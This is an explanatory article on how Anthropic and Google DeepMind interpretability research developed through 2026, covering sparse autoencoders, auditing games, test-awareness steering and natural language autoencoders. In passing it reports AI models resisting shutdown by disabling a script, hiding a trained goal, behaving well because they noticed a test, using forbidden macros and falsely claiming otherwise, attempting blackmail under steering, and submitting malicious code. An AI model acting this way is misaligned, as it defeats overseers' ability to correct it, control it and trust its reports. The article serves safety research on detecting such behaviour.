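Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point in a debate on X about DeepMind's report. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not work better on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they use a few sensible concepts. If they don't, he argued, that shows a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where he saw little reason to expect it to help.

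Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of the reasons he had changed his mind. He also cited failures on other tasks, known flaws such as missing features, and the difficulty of finding good uses for SAEs. He would have been happy if SAE probes had been slightly worse than linear ones, but he thought the large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

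Marks's objection is a good one against the probes that used only a few features, but it doesn't explain why a linear probe without that limit also did worse on the SAE's full reconstructions. That result is evidence of a flaw in the SAEs themselves, although the drop in performance was fairly small.

Marks agreed that poor reconstruction should count against SAEs in particular. But he thought people should lower their expectations of the whole field when a method that involves no interpretability does just as well. He counted linear probes as such a method when researchers use them only as classifiers. Arthur Conmy of DeepMind said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

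Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding to decide which features a classifier may use. His team had done this earlier with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the features related to gender without needing any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that his method would work on harder problems, but he still thought interpretability could help when the right data is impossible to collect. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

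### The auditing game

Nanda said he was especially interested in tasks that involve understanding or debugging a model, partly because of an experiment by Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic. In this "auditing game", published in March 2025, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study the same model, which exploits biases in reward models.

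Anthropic had trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such biases. One supposed bias was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws, so the goal itself gave the model a reason to keep quiet.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which SAEs have proved useful. But the team also points out that the investigators in the game had a dataset in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", or finding texts by their meaning. A real model with a hidden goal might not come with such revealing documents. Marks had already acknowledged that semantic search did well in the game. The SAE in the original game was not neutral either, because its training data included the invented documents.

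Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), including Marks, removed that last advantage in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the same hidden goal and examined it with an SAE that had not been trained on the documents. One feature was active when the model exploited several different biases, such as adding pointless decimal places, recommending films and encouraging users to vote. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry. No teams played the game this time, and the researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor guess the goal.

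Anthropic's researchers ran a larger comparison in March 2026. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent found the behaviour about 37% of the time through ordinary conversation and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. Those tools used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts and did not look inside the model under investigation.

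SAEs gave only limited help overall, but made a big difference in one case. Some of the models subtly argued against AI regulation, and in one group of these the agent never discovered the behaviour through conversation. The SAE tool gave it a list of the features most active across 50 everyday prompts. The list included features for AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask the right questions.

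These results roughly match DeepMind's own view of SAEs. They also suggest that a good tool isn't always enough, because the agent often underused helpful tools or failed to recognise the important evidence in their output.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic also used SAEs to examine a model it was about to release. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 artificial scenarios that tempt an AI system to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model did nothing wrong in any of them, whereas its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognized the tests.

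Anthropic's researchers used an SAE to compare the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content had become more active on the test scenarios. The researchers then suppressed ten SAE features that seemed related to noticing a test.

They also tried four simple steering vectors. They made one by subtracting the model's activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from its activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". Subtracting this vector from the model's activations as it ran should make the model treat the scenario as more real.

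All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. With most of them, it misbehaved in 0–5% of the scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. When the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones, the model did not misbehave, so the misbehaviour was not just the result of disturbing its activations.

This is good evidence that awareness of testing improved the model's score, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the test. The model misbehaved in at most a few of 50 trials in scenarios about sabotaging research, and it still never misbehaved in scenarios about financial crime.

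The main alternative explanation is that the vectors represented something besides awareness of testing. If a vector also contained part of the model's representation of ethical behaviour, subtracting it would make the model behave worse even if the model didn't care whether it was being tested. Anthropic could not rule this out, but considered it unlikely because the sentences used to make the vectors have nothing to do with good or bad behaviour. Google DeepMind mentions the same problem and also doubts that it explains the result.

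DeepMind's team focuses more on which method worked best. The team notes that SAEs, despite years of research, did not beat a vector made from a single pair of prompts. In 2024, the team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept like this one.

However, Anthropic did not design the experiment to test which method was better. It chose the steering strengths by trial and error and scaled the SAE features differently from the simple vectors. In a second experiment with longer conversations, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the simple vector for fictional scenarios were the two directions that clearly increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. SAEs had also helped the researchers notice the problem inside the model.

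### Are neurons unreadable after all?

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had concluded that SAEs are a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, such as features that show whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. The team thought that researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better to build a dataset for it. It acknowledged a partial exception in other researchers' work, where SAEs made better detectors of personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

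Both teams had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed too tangled to interpret. In 2026, researchers outside the two companies challenged that assumption.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons because they used the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons themselves, before the mixing, and could explain the same behaviour with about a hundredth as many units. They also used a better method for estimating how much each neuron matters.

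Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". When they kept about 200 neurons working normally and fixed all the others at their average values, the model's preference for the right verb barely changed. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller, and unlike neurons, SAE features leave part of the activation unexplained. The researchers also repeated Anthropic's work on questions like the one about Dallas and Austin. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons.

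In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on a much newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers at each step, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that was far more important than the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would be active on a passage. It was right 95% of the time, although the passages used for comparison were random text, which makes the task easier.

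Their colleague Nick Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Olah had found a feature for cars in an image model that seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the model was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says no later layer recovers it. He thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated roles first responded to one idea and then came to respond to related ones as well. One neuron, for example, first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself".

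In early checks of another Qwen model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if one counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He calls his argument a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

The treatment of weak activations is another important difference from Anthropic's 2023 study, in which Bricken and colleagues counted them when rating neurons. Tigges and colleagues reply, in effect, that weak activations hardly affect what the model does. Their 2.9% result supports this for overall prediction, but a small average loss could still hide larger effects on rare behaviours, which are often the ones safety researchers want to find.

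## Are the two teams still making different bets at the end of 2026?

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay with much higher hopes for the field. It compared the eventual aim to an MRI scan for AI models. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 and encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability.

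In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more modest statement. The team had spent the year moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which aims to explain nearly all of a network's computation. It now favoured what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing safety problems first and using the simplest method that works on them. A tool could meet Amodei's target without explaining most of a model's computation, but Anthropic's team had long treated the fuller explanation as its main goal.

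### The pragmatic procedure

Google DeepMind recommends starting with a goal for future models, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden aim. Researchers can't study those models yet, so they choose a measurable task on today's models to stand in for the goal. The auditing game is one example of such a proxy task.

They then try the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector, and develop something new only if these fail. They also keep checking the proxy, because a method can score well on it without solving the real problem. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss models that lie without writing down their intent.

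Researchers on DeepMind's team may also start from curiosity, but they aim for a two-week limit, after which they look for a task that their findings help with. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once before moving on.

The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that simple methods can be enough. While the model was solving maths problems on a computer, a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally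 resisted even with the clearer prompt.

### Why the team gave up on near-complete explanations

DeepMind's researchers gave several technical reasons. The reconstruction error of SAEs showed no sign of going away. Larger SAEs kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, so the error contains real information as well as noise. When a researcher switches off one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one did. Newer models are even harder to study because they reason at length, use tools and act over many steps.

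The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It thinks interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the rules of thumb. It doesn't rule out a full explanation given enough time, and it wants some researchers to keep trying. But it thinks they should judge their progress by what their methods can do rather than by reconstruction error.

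The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will arrive within two to five years.

### How Lindsey's group works

DeepMind's statement compares this procedure with that of Jack Lindsey, who led a group of five at Anthropic and helped describe the contrast. His group starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries many tools until it understands it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that.

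One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a precise goal before noticing that the model's activations varied most along a direction that seemed to represent this character. This gave them a measurable question, which was whether holding that direction at a high value would make the model harder to jailbreak.

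The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of testing also began with curiosity about what steering would do. A fixed target, such as stopping the model from mentioning tests, could have misled the researchers. Several steering vectors did this without making the model misbehave, so judging them by that target alone would have hidden the more important finding. Choosing the vector that caused the most misbehaviour would have been worse, because the researchers wanted to measure how much the model misbehaved.

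DeepMind's team thinks this style works for Lindsey's group because the group has good research taste and is often among the first to look inside a new Claude model, so it has a good chance of finding something important wherever it looks. The team doesn't expect most researchers to have these advantages.

Early access can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's researchers have it too. They read through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found the work much more productive once they had a goal in mind. Temperament may explain part of the difference. The disagreement was also friendly. Lindsey and four other Anthropic researchers, Sam Marks, Joshua Batson, Wes Gurnee and Emmanuel Ameisen, commented on drafts of the statement.

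### The case for deeper research

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the planning itself. In a comment on the statement, he argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that almost nobody can predict their uses. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin explaining how their theories would change the world before inventing them. He thought a ten-year deadline would make such work even less likely.

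Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes in smaller steps. He thought that practical methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe even if researchers couldn't know beforehand that they would. Ngo accepted that such work might reduce risk but thought this would depend on luck. He also worried that research on whether models know they are being tested could shift from fixing models to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

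The statement had already conceded part of Ngo's point by acknowledging that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and that the team disagrees internally about how much of it to do. But its authors think this kind of research already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. Neither side offered much evidence of how often such research produces useful results. The team's own experience is some evidence against it, since its researchers felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether SAEs would fulfil their promise.

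Four days after the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that a detailed understanding of mechanisms is especially valuable when researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour which explanation is right, for example when the model may be scheming. DeepMind's team would welcome a complex method that was shown to work on such a case. The disagreement is about how long researchers should work on a method before they have to show that it works.

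### Natural language autoencoders

Two researchers who had found little benefit in SAE probes ended up on different teams. Joshua Engels co-wrote DeepMind's statement. Subhash Kantamneni joined Anthropic, where he helped lead work on its main new interpretability tool of 2026, the natural language autoencoder (NLA).

Instead of a list of features that somebody has to interpret, an NLA turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system with two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

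1. The verbalizer receives one activation, h, in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. During the main training, a penalty also helps keep the descriptions readable.

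They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

Guessing the average activation every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

A description can score well without being true. The two parts could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some copying but little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

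They also tested whether a description captured something the model uses. In the couplet about the carrot, the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning its rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then used the difference between the results as a steering vector. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

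### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had decided, from very little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

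In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

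A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview was more worrying. The model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's output never mentioned doing so.

The researchers also looked for awareness of testing that Opus 4.6 didn't put into words. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the NLA's descriptions referred to a test. This method flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned testing in writing. A rate just above 5% is weak evidence when the background rate is 4%, but the rates also moved in the expected direction when the team steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing.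 On one blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer responses than a check of the model's written text did.

The strongest comparison with SAEs came from the auditing game, in which the target model had a hidden goal of exploiting reward models. An AI agent with an NLA could discover this goal without access to the model's training data. SAEs trained on similar general text revealed individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the target model and so already contained some of its hidden knowledge. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

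### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. They advise reading descriptions for broad themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They could check this advice only for claims about the text. Claims about what the model is thinking are much harder to check, and they are the main reason to use an NLA.

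Other researchers argue that the training method is partly to blame. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. A description can identify an activation without explaining it well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a worse problem in an artificial setting where the right answers were known. The two parts consistently developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording.

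In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce the false claims in the descriptions. They worked with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and used a second model to reward true statements and penalize false ones. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate when done as a short final stage of training, but vague when done throughout.

They also found that some kinds of useful information became less common late in training, even as reconstruction kept improving. DeepMind similarly complained that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make SAEs more useful. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which NLAs were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

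### The Jacobian lens and the older tools

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, followed in July. It identifies the words that a direction inside a model makes the model more likely to produce. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final word-scoring step directly to an earlier activation, which ignores the layers in between. A Jacobian, a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, can help account for those layers. Anthropic has also reported finding a "workspace" in Claude for thoughts that don't appear in its output.

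Anthropic's researchers kept using dictionary features alongside the new tools. In May 2026, Anthropic described a problem with the usual way of labelling these features. Two cross-layer transcoder features both seemed to represent the colour green, but only one of them changed Claude's answer to a question about the colour of grass when it was suppressed. The other turned out to represent colour codes used in programming.

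The team then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten deliberately difficult groups of lookalike features and asked it to pick the one that mattered in each. On the scoring scale, 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Using the texts that activated each feature most, which are the usual basis for labels, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding information about which later features each one influenced improved the score to 0.381.

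The method also helped in a safety test. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and strengthening that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have also returned to neurons, which need no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the J-lens to help choose neurons for safety tasks. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search.

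### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced that its priorities had changed substantially over the past year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had historically focused on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses more on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

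One reason is that monitoring models by reading what they write may become less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to develop and test monitors that work directly on activations.

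In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have also put considerable effort into investigating incidents like this, where it matters what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation influenced it.

Anthropic's team still does basic science, but on a broader subject. It now studies how models think at several levels of abstraction, and how their training generalizes to new situations. This could help Anthropic predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, which would be useful even without a complete map of the model's features.

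### Where the teams agree and differ

Both teams now give priority to safety problems in current models, and neither mainly aims to reverse-engineer models almost completely. Both have also put interpretability methods to practical use. In January 2026, DeepMind's researchers published *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, which tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing probes often failed when inputs became much longer. For example, averaging a probe's scores over a long document can hide a short harmful passage, which would still stand out if the highest score were used. New designs handled long inputs better, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other kinds of change in the inputs. Combining probes with a language model that checks requests gave good accuracy with little computation, and the research informed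 the monitoring of Gemini in public use.

Researchers must choose in advance what a probe detects, such as whether a request is harmful, while an NLA can point them to something they hadn't thought to look for, as it did with the Russian replies. But an NLA costs far more to run, and its explanations can include made-up evidence. DeepMind's team also values tools for unexpected discoveries, so the two approaches are compatible. Still, Anthropic has invested more visibly in new ways to read a model's internal states, while DeepMind's stated rule is to try simpler methods first.

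The teams' views of written reasoning differ less than they seem to. DeepMind recommended it as a starting point in December 2025, just after using it to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Anthropic's warning about it came a year later and concerned newer models. If models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down, DeepMind's procedure would also lead its researchers to look inside them sooner.

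The two teams still differ most clearly on how long researchers should explore before testing their findings on an objective task. Anthropic's update changes which problems its team puts first but doesn't adopt DeepMind's time limits.
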